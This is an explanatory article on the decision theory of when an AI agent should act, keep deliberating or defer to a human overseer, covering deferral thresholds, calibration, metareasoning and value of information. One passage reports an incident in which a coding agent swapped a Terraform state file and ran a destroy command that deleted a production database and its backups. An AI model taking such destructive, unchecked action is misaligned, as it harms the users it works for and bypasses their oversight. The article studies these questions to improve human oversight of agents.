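# How an AI agent should decide when to stop deliberating and defer to a human

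## The choice between acting, thinking longer and asking

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose its own steps towards a goal. Anthropic's policy paper *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until it finishes the task or needs input from a person. At each turn of the loop, the agent can act on its present judgement, deliberate further or defer. Deliberation here means any computation before acting, such as reasoning, planning, running a check or searching records. Deferring means letting the overseer, the person who set the task or is responsible for it, settle the matter. Choosing among these options, and in particular deciding when to stop deliberating and defer, is partly a problem in decision theory and partly a practical design problem.

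The choice is easy to overlook because an agent usually makes it without any visible sign. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that it is implicit whenever an agent commits a change or calls a tool, meaning that it has other software do something such as run a database query. By going ahead, the agent has chosen not to ask and, by the same reasoning, not to think any longer. An agent that fixes a bug in forty steps could have consulted someone at each step, and was usually right not to.

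An agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, as Anthropic notes, but one that never stops to ask will eventually misread what the user intended. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote to shape the model's behaviour, counts needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. It also asks the model to give proper weight to irreversible outcomes and to raise concerns before starting a task where possible, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one never started.

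### What the overseer can supply

An agent may ask a human for several different things. Often it lacks a fact, which may be about what the overseer wants. In its specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI advises working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking clarifying questions.

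In other cases the agent has enough information but needs a person to judge its plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Plan Mode for this. The agent sets out everything it intends to do, and the user edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts. Anthropic introduced Plan Mode because users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts when a task produces dozens of them.

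An agent may also need to ask for permission before acting. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Claude Code by default can read freely within the folder where it starts but must get a person's approval before it modifies code or systems. The same document describes an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions, where the company would probably want a person to approve before the agent starts cancelling them.

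Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how common each kind is. The company had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, which is a request for judgement on a plan. In roughly 46%, it lacked facts: diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarification of a vague request (13%), or credentials or access (12%), although the last could just as well count as permission. In 11%, it asked for approval before an action. The figures cover one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, so the proportions may be quite different for an agent that handles invoices.

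Further thought helps more with a missing fact than with an unknown preference or a lack of authority. The agent may be able to find a missing fact in a log file or policy document without asking anyone. A preference that the user has never expressed is harder to look up. And an agent can be 99.9% sure that cancelling a subscription would save money and still have no authority to cancel it. Many real cases involve more than one of these problems. Anthropic describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap and could probably find it on the company's shared drive, but it pauses to ask whether it should look there.

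### A database clean-up

The discussion below uses one numerical example. An agent tidying a company's customer database is about to delete some records that it believes are duplicates. It estimates the probability that it is right at 0.90. Wrongly deleting the records of real, separate customers carries a loss of 100, and a correct deletion carries none. Asking the overseer carries a loss of 5, and one more check, such as comparing billing histories, carries a loss of 1. The units are arbitrary but can be read roughly as minutes of staff time. Reconstructing the lost records would take a hundred minutes, and the five minutes for a question cover someone interrupting their own work, looking at the case and replying, as well as the delay to the task.

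The expected loss of an option is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent deletes the records now, the loss is 0 with probability 0.90 and 100 with probability 0.10, so the expected loss is 10. If it asks, and the overseer reliably knows the answer, the loss is 5 either way. The agent should therefore ask, even though nine times in ten the overseer will only confirm what the agent already believed.

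The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write *p* for the probability that the agent is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of error), and asking is the cheaper option whenever its own cost is below that, which is to say when

*p* < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of error).

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold, and the agent defers when its probability of being right is below it. In the example the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, so the agent, at 0.90, defers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

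The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the same agent with the same 0.90 should behave differently in different settings. Suppose the database keeps deleted records for thirty days, so a wrong deletion costs only 20. The threshold falls to 0.75 and the agent should go ahead, at an expected cost of 2. If a wrong deletion cost 1,000, the threshold would be 0.995. If an error costs less than a question, the threshold is below zero and the agent should never ask. Much everyday agent work may be like this. In a sample of about a million tool calls by agents running on Claude, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, though a reversible mistake can still have a high cost. The formula also assumes that both costs are known and fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge as a limitation of their model.

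### Where the 0.90 comes from

The 0.90 is the agent's own estimate of its chance of being right. Nobody can check a single estimate, because the records either are duplicates or are not. A long run of estimates can be checked, and it can go wrong in two ways.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated probabilities and how often it succeeds. An agent that says 0.90 on a hundred occasions is calibrated if it is right on ninety of them and overconfident if it is right on seventy. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. An agent can have either without the other. Suppose three agents each face the same 100 deletions, of which 90 would be correct, and all apply the 0.95 threshold with the costs above.

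| Agent | Stated probability | Correct deletions | What it does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.90 for all 100 | 90 of 100 | Asks about all 100 | 500 |
| Discerning | 0.98 for 50, 0.82 for the other 50 | 49 of 50, 41 of 50 | Acts on 50, asks about 50 | 350 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 for 50, 0.96 for the other 50 | 49 of 50, 41 of 50 | Acts on all 100 | 1,000 |

The uniform agent is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. It cannot tell its good deletions from its bad ones, so it has to ask about every one. The overconfident agent sorts the cases exactly as well as the discerning agent does, but its confidence numbers are too high, and it has the highest cost in the table. Overconfidence is easier to fix than a lack of discrimination. Given enough past results, a designer can have the system read 0.99 as 0.98 and 0.96 as 0.82, which reduces the cost from 1,000 to 350.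 This correction can't help the uniform agent, because it gives all hundred cases the same number, and any change to that number affects them all equally.

Language models show the same asymmetry. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the model. Relabelling cut the gap to between 0.005 and 0.032. Stated confidence was poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one only 53% to 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%, and the discerning agent in the table would score 72%. Relabelling that keeps the scores in order cannot change the models' percentages. Confidence computed from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own outputs did better, at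 63% to 75%.

Good calibration on average can also hide large errors that cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred various models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they deferred to a human. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the inferred estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on judging whether online comments were toxic. An overseer who saw only the average would have trusted the model too much on some tasks and too little on others. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) argues more generally that a large average calibration error proves there is a problem, but a small one does not rule one out.

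### What the simple rule leaves out

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in an agent's estimates has exactly the same effect as a shift in its threshold. If the true probability for the customer records is 0.90, an agent that adds 0.06 to every probability will state 0.96, delete them, and incur an expected loss of 10, compared with 5 for asking. It will ask only when its true chance of being right is below 0.89. This error matters less when the true probability is closer to the threshold. At 0.94, the biased agent would also act instead of asking, but its expected loss would be only slightly higher, at 6 compared with 5.

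The overseer may be wrong too. Shaikh derives the rule for an agent that escalates to a stronger but fallible AI model, and the same algebra applies to a fallible person. If the overseer is right with probability *q*, and the overseer's mistakes cost as much as the agent's, the threshold becomes *q* − (cost of asking / cost of error). When *q* is 0.98, the threshold is 0.93, and asking about the customer records has an expected cost of 7: 5 for the question and 2 for the chance of a bad answer. Acting alone has an expected cost of 10. At *q* = 0.95 the two options cost the same, and below that the agent does better to act alone. This assumes that *q* is the same for easy and hard cases, which overstates the overseer's reliability, since agents will tend to ask about the hard ones.

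An overseer can fail to catch an agent's mistake. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how Claude Code destroyed an online course platform's database while removing duplicate cloud resources. Terraform, the tool that had created the duplicates, keeps a file listing the resources it controls. The agent replaced the current file with an older one that described the live platform, and Grigorev did not notice. It then said it would remove everything with a single Terraform command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found that logical and let it run. The command deleted two and a half years of student submissions and the automatic backups, but Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data after about 24 hours. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. If the agent had stopped to ask whether to go ahead, he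 might well have said yes, so checking what the file listed would probably have been more useful than getting his approval.

That look would have been deliberation, which the simple rule ignores. In the running example, another check costs 1. If the check were certain to reveal whether the records are duplicates, the agent would not need to ask the overseer. If it revealed nothing, the agent would still ask, bringing the total cost to 6. Real checks fall between these extremes. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more computation, minus the cost of that computation. Ignoring it can lead to worse decisions. In a simulation by Shaikh, a rule that compared only escalating now with finishing alone escalated 68% of cases and got 93.4% of answers right. A rule that also allowed for the evidence still to come escalated 40% and got 96.0% right, at lower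 cost. Shaikh built the simulation so that the evidence was informative, and an agent whose further reasoning only repeats its first guess would see no such gain.

There are four main views of how an agent should choose once these complications are taken into account. The first is that it should compare the expected values of acting, thinking longer and asking. The second is that designers should let the agent learn from past cases when to hand over. The third is that the agent should defer because the overseer knows what the task is for, while the agent can only infer it. The fourth is that designers should fix in advance which actions need a person, however confident the agent may be. Much of the disagreement is about whether agents can tell when they will be wrong, whether longer thought can replace a question, and whether the overseer's answer is useful enough to justify asking.

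## Stopping when further thought no longer pays

An agent that compares expected values can apply the same comparison to its own thinking. It should keep thinking while some available computation is worth more than the time and resources it takes, and stop when none is. Researchers call this rational metareasoning, where metareasoning means reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop.

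*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two papers from 1968. J. E. Matheson extended an existing theory of what information is worth to a decision-maker so that it covered the results of calculations. The mathematician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control the search in a chess program. Good later distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Computer scientists developed these ideas in the 1980s, partly for urgent decisions. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman applied them to a high-stakes medical problem, where a program decided how much effort to spend on inference before acting, based on incomplete knowledge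 of how well that inference performed.

### The value of computation

Let *b* stand for what the agent currently believes, and *V*(*b*) for the expected utility of the best action given that belief. A computation *c* will change the belief to some *b′*, which the agent cannot know in advance. In these symbols, the value of computation is

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[*V*(*b′*)] − *V*(*b*) − cost(*c*),

where E averages over the results the computation might produce, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks they are. If the same action would be best whatever the result, the first two terms cancel and only the cost remains. So a computation can be interesting, and can even make the agent much more confident, and still not be worth running.

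Deliberation usually takes more than one computation, and an early one may be useful only because of those that follow. Hay and colleagues therefore model deliberation as a metalevel decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are the available computations and stopping. Each computation carries a penalty and moves the agent to a new belief. When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the best real action under its current belief. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the same framework and defines the value of a computation as the improvement from performing it and continuing optimally, minus the penalties for the whole sequence. An agent that follows the formula above uses a one-step rule, which values each computation as if it were the last.

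In this framework, asking the overseer is another action with a known penalty, here 5. How an agent should determine that penalty is a separate problem.

### Checking the customer records

Suppose that a check on the customer records passes with probability 0.95 if the agent's plan to delete them is right and 0.20 if it is wrong. The agent initially puts the probability that its plan is right at 0.90, so it expects a pass with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the plan is right to 0.855/0.875, or about 0.977, and a failure lowers it to 0.36.

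If the check passes, deleting has an expected loss of about 2.29, so the agent deletes. If the check fails, the agent asks. Including the check itself, the expected loss is 1 + 0.875 × 2.29 + 0.125 × 5, or about 3.63, compared with 5 for asking at once. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by about 1.4.

The same calculation works for any sequence of results, as long as the checks are independent, meaning that if you already knew the truth about the records, the result of one check wouldn't help you predict the result of another.

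| Results so far | Probability right | Delete now | Ask now | Check once more, then delete or ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| Pass | 0.977 | 2.29 | 5.00 | 1.79 |
| Fail | 0.360 | 64.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Pass, pass | 0.995 | 0.49 | 5.00 | 1.37 |
| Pass, fail | 0.728 | 27.23 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Pass, fail, pass | 0.927 | 7.30 | 5.00 | 2.98 |

An agent that picks the option with the lowest expected loss in each row will run a second check if the first passes, delete if both pass, and ask as soon as a check fails. Its expected loss from the start is about 3.19. It has no reason to run a third check after two passes, because the expected loss from deleting is then 0.49 and the check itself would add 1.

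Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the records could save at most the 5 that asking costs, so the agent should average no more than five checks, though any single case can run longer. They describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If simulated successes and failures of the second option keep cancelling out, the best policy keeps simulating, and no fixed number of simulations is sure to be enough.

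### Why a one-step rule can stop too early

After one pass and one fail, the agent's probability of being right is about 0.73, so under the one-step rule it should ask the human. Another pass would raise the probability only to 0.93, still below the deferral threshold of 0.95, and another fail would lower it. The agent would ask either way, so by the one-step formula another check would produce a net loss of 1.

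Two passes would raise the probability to 0.984, where deleting has an expected loss of 1.63. Suppose the agent plans to check, check again if the first check passes, delete if both pass and ask if either fails. The first check adds 1 to the loss. The agent reaches the second check about 75% of the time and gets both passes about 67% of the time. The plan's expected loss is about 4.50, compared with 5 for asking. The one-step rule misses this plan because all of the plan's benefit comes from the second check, though the same rule would recommend that second check at 0.93, as the last row of the table shows.

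Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too soon but never too late, because whenever it recommends another computation, the best policy also keeps computing. They also show that stopping is safe if the rule recommends it now and in every state the agent could reach from here. The agent at 0.73 doesn't meet this condition, because it can reach 0.93.

In the running example, the mistake raises the overall expected cost only from 3.16 to 3.19, because the better plan saves 0.50 only when the agent gets a pass and then a fail, which happens about 6% of the time. For an agent that began at 0.73, the rule would add the full 0.50 every time. The loss can be larger when there are many options. In simulations with 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that the one-step rule's performance levelled off because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.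 Their "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of computations ahead but about only one option at a time, did much better. In the database example only one option is uncertain, so the blinkered policy would find the 4.50 plan.

One-step rules have nevertheless worked well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption behind the rule is "untenable in general", but also reported that an Othello program built on it soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues had similar success with Go on a small board. Their program stopped simulating a move when the estimated value of another simulation was too low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the same engine using a standard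 method. They had to find the stopping threshold by experiment, though, because they could not directly calculate what a saved simulation would be worth later.

### Checks that share a blind spot

The figure of 3.19 depends on the second check being independent of the first. Suppose the agent instead compares the same billing histories again. If the records belong to two customers who share a company account, and the first comparison missed this, the second will miss it too. Because the result is always the same, repeating the check after a pass leaves the probability at 0.977 and is worth −1. An agent that always does this has an expected cost of 4.50 instead of 3.63.

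It is worse if the agent treats the repeated result as new evidence, because it will then believe that its probability of being right is 0.995 when it is still 0.977. If the loss from a wrong deletion is 100, this does little further harm, because the agent should delete at either probability. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold for deleting rises to 0.995. Two independent passes would bring the probability to 0.9951, just above the threshold, so the agent deletes. But if the second pass was only a repeat, the expected loss from deleting is about 23, compared with 5 for asking. An agent that checks its work by rereading its own reasoning may be making this mistake, and the value-of-computation formula will not reveal it, because the formula assumes that the agent's beliefs about its checks are correct.

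### The cost of deciding how long to think

A person can work out the best policy by hand when there is one kind of check with two possible results, but larger problems are much harder. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm showed that three choices most metareasoning systems face in some form are all at least NP-hard, which means that computer scientists believe no method can solve every large case quickly.

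An agent may have to decide how to divide its thinking time among several problems. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has until morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, its best plan splits the time between two cities, but with six, it should spend all the time on the third. Dividing the time is hard even when the company knows exactly how much each hour will save. An agent may also have to choose which actions to evaluate when there isn't time to evaluate them all. This choice remains NP-hard even if the agent can evaluate each action at most once and every action turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

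They regard their result about choosing which tests to run as the most significant. In their example, a robot reaches a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains by descending a staircase or jumping a hole, but a wrong guess destroys it, so it must be certain or walk away. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other single test can settle the matter. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen for it to land, then choose the second test based on what it hears. A rule that looks only one test ahead would never start by dropping the object. In its general form, this problem is PSPACE-hard, a category that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

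Conitzer and Sandholm show that an agent cannot always follow the policy that decision theory recommends, because finding that policy may take too long. They do not intend this as an argument against metareasoning. Their results concern worst cases and assume a fixed amount of thinking time. They leave open how hard the problem is when the agent must instead weigh the benefit of more thinking against its drawbacks, as the agent with the database does.

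This leads to a regress. If choosing computations takes computation, the agent also has to decide how much effort to put into choosing, and then how much to put into that decision. At 0.73, the better plan saves the agent 0.50 compared with asking. If the effort of working out the plan outweighs that saving, the agent should have asked, but it can't know the saving until it has done the work. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) proves that for a broad class of planning problems, deciding when to think is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. The paper still calls the exact solution "utterly impractical". The metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than the planning it controls, it requires advance knowledge of how the planner will progress, and setting it up may mean solving the original problem first.

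Most researchers use approximations. Lin and colleagues use a one-step rule and recalculate at every step, so an agent that acts now can still decide to think later. This works for a vehicle that can reconsider after each move, but not for an agent whose action can't be undone, such as deleting records. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) observes that most recent studies have relied on similar shortcuts, kept to small problems, or both.

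Another response is to do the hard thinking before the moment of decision. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed judging an agent by whether its program is the best one its hardware could run in its environment, a standard they call bounded optimality. On this standard, the agent does not have to justify each decision about how long to think. A designer could calculate the table above once and have the agent look up its current probability in it. The designer still has to decide how much work to put into the table, but the same work can serve thousands of deletions. Philosophers have responded similarly. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), describes two replies to the regress, which are to weaken the standards of rationality or to judge an act by the rationality of the deliberation behind it.

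### Training a language model to think when it helps

A designer cannot write out such a table for a language model that answers open-ended questions, but can train the model to behave roughly as if it had one. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did this for chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They rewarded each chain for how much it increased the log-probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, and subtracted a length penalty of 0.1 times the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) in the chain.

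In each round of training, the model wrote four reasoning chains for every question, and De Sabbata and colleagues kept the one with the highest reward among those that reached the right answer. They then trained the original model on the chains they had kept. A short chain would earn a higher reward than a long one that made the right answer only slightly more likely.

They tested the method on three small models, with questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The trained models were about as accurate as those trained with STaR, an earlier method that selects reasoning chains only for correctness, and wrote 20% to 27% fewer tokens. They wrote 36% to 37% fewer tokens than the original models did when prompted to reason step by step.

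A model could make savings like these by reasoning less about every question. To test for this, De Sabbata and colleagues labelled a question easy if one of the original models could answer it without reasoning, and hard if it could not. After their training, Mistral-7B, one of the three models, averaged 32 tokens on easy questions and 125 on hard ones, compared with 98 and 149 after STaR. Most of the saving therefore came from easy questions, as the theory recommends. The models also wrote 29% to 55% fewer tokens than their STaR versions on a broad exam outside the training data, though one scored 54.5%, compared with 56.3% for STaR.

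The trained models do not calculate the value of a computation when they answer. They rely on patterns learned from questions with known answers, and those patterns may not suit a different kind of task. The models also could not ask anyone for help. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test their method on agents, but they suggest that a designer could include the number of tool calls in the penalty for computation.

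Some of the steps an agent takes to inform a decision also change the world. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of costs and benefits to agents that operate software through its graphical interface. These agents may have to click through the program to look something up, and a single tool call can both return information and carry out an action. The paper therefore tracks tool calls separately from interactions with the software. The database agent can safely treat comparing billing histories as a computation with a cost of 1, but not a trial merge of two records to check for errors, because the trial may itself do the damage the agent is trying to avoid.

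### Handing over in mid-reasoning

Shaikh models deferral directly. A small "junior" model works on a task and can hand it to a larger "senior" model at any step. As the junior model writes, the system uses signals such as its uncertainty about the next token to update the estimated probability that the finished answer will be right. The system learns how to turn these signals into a probability from past attempts with known outcomes. Choosing when to hand over is then an optimal stopping problem, which means finding the best moment to end a process that keeps producing information.

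If the only choice is to hand over now or finish alone, the junior should hand over when its probability of success is below

*q* − (cost of handing over / cost of error) + (cost of the remaining steps / cost of error),

where *q* is the probability that the senior is right. The first two terms are the threshold for a fallible overseer. The last reflects the fact that finishing alone also costs something, which makes an early handover look more attractive. In Shaikh's simulation, *q* is 0.90, an error costs 1, a handover costs 0.15 and each of 40 steps costs 0.002. The threshold starts at about 0.83 and falls to 0.75 at the end. The junior's initial chance of success is only 0.60, so this rule hands over 62% of tasks after a single token.

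That is usually a mistake, because waiting one more step carries a penalty of 0.002 and may reveal a lot. The benefit of waiting comes from being able to respond differently to good and bad news, as the holder of a stock option can. Shaikh points out that waiting does not raise the junior's expected probability of success, because accurate estimates stay the same on average from one step to the next. To account for the benefit of waiting, Shaikh works backwards from the last step, comparing the loss from handing over at each point with the expected loss from continuing. The best policy still uses a threshold at every step. In the simulation, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, so the junior gives up early only when failure is almost certain. The threshold then jumps to 0.75.

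The pattern depends on the penalty for each step. When Shaikh raised it tenfold, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the junior would hand over almost regardless of its confidence. The threshold then fell to about 0.20 near step 37 before rising again. An agent that faces a large penalty for its next computation may therefore do best to ask at once, even if it should wait when the penalty is small.

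All of this assumes that the running probability is accurate. Shaikh proves that at the threshold for the simple choice between handing over and finishing, the extra loss from inaccurate probabilities is at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average size of the inaccuracy. In the database example, the agent that stated 0.96 when the true probability was 0.90 had an extra loss of 5, within the bound of 100 × 0.06 = 6. At any other threshold the bound needs an additional term, because even a tiny inaccuracy can make the agent choose a clearly worse option.

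The simulation only partly supports Shaikh's conclusion that designers should improve the probabilities before they refine the decision rule. When 30% of the junior's failures produced signals that looked like success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over less often even though it needed more help. No threshold can recover those cases, but the decision rule also mattered. With accurate probabilities, replacing the simple rule with the optimal one cut the average total cost, including errors, from about 0.195 to 0.151. Wrongly treating mildly dependent successive signals as independent did less harm, raising the cost from 0.153 to 0.158.

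Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 short programming tasks. The junior model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and solved 62.3% of the tasks. The senior model, from the same family, had 7 billion and solved 80.9%. Handing over mid-answer raised accuracy to 74.7%. The system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. It used slightly fewer tokens in total than the junior model alone, because it abandoned answers that were likely to fail. Letting the junior model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over took about 40% more tokens to reach similar accuracy. These counts treat the two models' tokens as equal, although the senior model's take more computation to produce.

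The test used one constant threshold, so it does not show whether the value of waiting matters for real models. The senior solved about 96% of the tasks the junior could do, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the junior failed. A threshold that fixes *q* at the senior's overall success rate of 80.9% would therefore greatly overstate how much help the junior gets when it is stuck.

### When a person receives the task

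Shaikh's agent hands over to a model that is always available at a constant price, takes the whole task and never gives it back. A person differs on each point. How much a question disrupts someone depends on what they are doing and how many questions they have already had that day. They may also take an hour to reply, and the agent can keep running checks or work on something else in the meantime. The choice between thinking and asking is therefore less sharp than it is for Shaikh's agent, since an agent working with a person can ask first and think while it waits.

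The value of a person's help may also depend on when the agent asks, whereas in Shaikh's model *q* is the same however far the junior has got. A person who receives a vague question early may have to redo the agent's work, and one who receives forty pages of reasoning may not read it. Deliberation can therefore make the person's help more useful, a benefit that the value-of-computation formula leaves out if it counts only the agent's own decision. For the agent at 0.73, one more check could not change its choice to ask. But if the check would show which fields in the records disagree, and so reduce the cost of the overseer's time from 5 to 3, the total for checking and asking would be 4 and the check would be worth running.

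A person may also know of preferences that are not recorded in any file, which a larger model reading the same files would miss. The person will often answer one question and leave the rest of the task to the agent. In the metalevel decision process, asking then becomes another way to change the agent's beliefs rather than the end of deliberation. It is more burdensome than a check but may reveal more, and the agent must still decide what to do with the answer.

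## Asking when the answer is worth more than the question costs

An agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to improve its decision by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. The expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it is called the value of information. Decision theorists applied this idea to experiments before anyone applied it to an agent's own thinking. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used it in their 1961 textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, to judge whether an experiment was worth performing, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*.

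The formula for a question *q* is the one for the value of computation, with the overseer's answer in place of the result of a calculation and the cost left out for now:

VOI(*q*, *b*) = E[*V*(*b′*)] − *V*(*b*).

In the database example, a reliable answer would reduce the expected loss from 10 to 0, so it is worth 10, twice what the question costs. No question about the records could be worth more than 10, because an answer can at most reveal the truth. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this upper limit equals the agent's expected regret, which is how much worse, on average, its best current action turns out than the action it would choose with full information.

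### Acting, asking or doing nothing

So far in the example, the agent could leave the records alone only if the overseer said so. Suppose it may now also decide this itself, and that leaving duplicates in the database causes a loss of 20, because staff will contact some customers twice and have to tidy up later. If *p* is the probability that the records are duplicates, deleting them has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *p*) and leaving them has an expected loss of 20 × *p*. An agent that could not ask would delete the records when *p* is above 0.83. If it can ask, and asking causes a loss of 5, it should leave the records alone when *p* is below 0.25, ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.95, and delete them when *p* is higher. The range for asking shrinks as the loss from asking grows, and it disappears when that loss exceeds about 16.7.

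Horvitz derived this pair of thresholds in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or make an appointment, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or drafted the appointment without asking.

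The thresholds should depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should need a higher probability before acting. For someone in a hurry, missing help is worse, so the threshold should be lower. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on long messages before turning to scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. Users could set the utilities or choose the two thresholds directly.

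Horvitz assigned a utility to asking directly instead of calculating it from the possible answers. This is reasonable for a question such as "Do you want me to schedule this?", because the answer settles what the agent should do. An agent choosing among questions that would each settle only part of the matter has to work out what it would do after each possible answer.

### Uncertainty is not enough

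Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, one that would raise the agent's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 and one that would lower it to 0.85. The agent would delete the records either way, with an expected loss of 5 or 15. The average is 10, the same as without asking, so the question is worth nothing. If the answers would instead move the probability to 1.00 or 0.80, the agent would delete the records at 1.00 and leave them alone at 0.80, with expected losses of 0 and 16. The average falls to 8, so the question is worth 2, which is still less than it costs.

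If the same actions remain available after the question, an answer cannot make the agent's decision worse in expectation, because the agent is free to ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version of this old result. The condition can fail when, for example, an agent asks which flight to book and the seat is gone by the time the reply comes.

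Many systems choose questions by information gain, which measures how much uncertainty an answer would remove, regardless of whether it affects the agent's decision. Suppose the two customer records are identical and the agent doesn't know which one a colleague entered first. If each is equally likely, the answer would remove one bit of uncertainty but could not affect what the agent should do. Learning whether the records belong to the same customer is worth 10, but information gain ranks that question lower because the agent is already fairly sure of the answer, so asking would remove only 0.47 bits.

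*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This excludes questions about irrelevant facts, but parts of the goal can also make no difference to the next action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two criteria on ambiguous questions, using OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini. The information-gain version and a rule that asked until uncertainty fell below a set level gave answers about as good as those from their own method, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

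The same principle applies when an agent investigates a problem itself. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) considers an agent whose plan has broken partway through and that can either patch the plan or make a new one. Measuring the damage first is useful only if it could turn out to be either mild enough to patch or severe enough that a new plan would be better. If the agent already knows the damage is severe, it should skip the measurement.

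People follow this logic only roughly. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments, 125 participants imagined situations such as being a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. When the list was long, they asked about the customer's preference more often if they had no idea what it was. When the list was short, this uncertainty made no clear difference, since they could read out everything. In another experiment, 118 participants rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Introducing some uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but further uncertainty added nothing. Making mistakes more serious added only about 4 points, although the theory would normally give the stakes much more weight.

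### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model supply everything the formula needs. Their agent starts with a list of things the user might want, and at each turn it follows these steps:

1. The model states a probability for each possibility on the list.
2. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
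3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, the system adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and has the model state its probabilities again. It then finds the best action under the new probabilities.
5. The system averages the expected utilities of those actions, then subtracts the expected utility of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

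This rule evaluates only one question at a time, so an agent using it can stop asking too early when two answers are useful only together. It also assumes the twentieth question is the same burden as the first.

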